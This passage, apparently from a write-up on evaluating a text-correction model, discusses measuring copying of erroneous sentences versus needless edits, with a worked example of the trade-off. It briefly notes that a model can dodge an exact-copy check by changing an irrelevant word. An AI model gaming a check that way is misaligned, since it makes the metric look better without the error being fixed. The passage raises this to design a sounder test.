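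Corrected references are an easy source of text that needs no change, as long as the instruction doesn't ask for a paraphrase. For text with errors, the test has to check whether the model edited the part that was wrong, as well as counting exact copies, because a model can avoid an exact copy by changing an irrelevant word.

How much each of the two rates matters depends on the share of sentences the system receives that contain errors. Suppose one sentence in five has an error, and training lowers copying of those sentences from 20% to 8% but raises needless edits to correct sentences from 5% to 10%. In 1,000 sentences, the model attempts 24 more corrections and makes 40 more needless edits.
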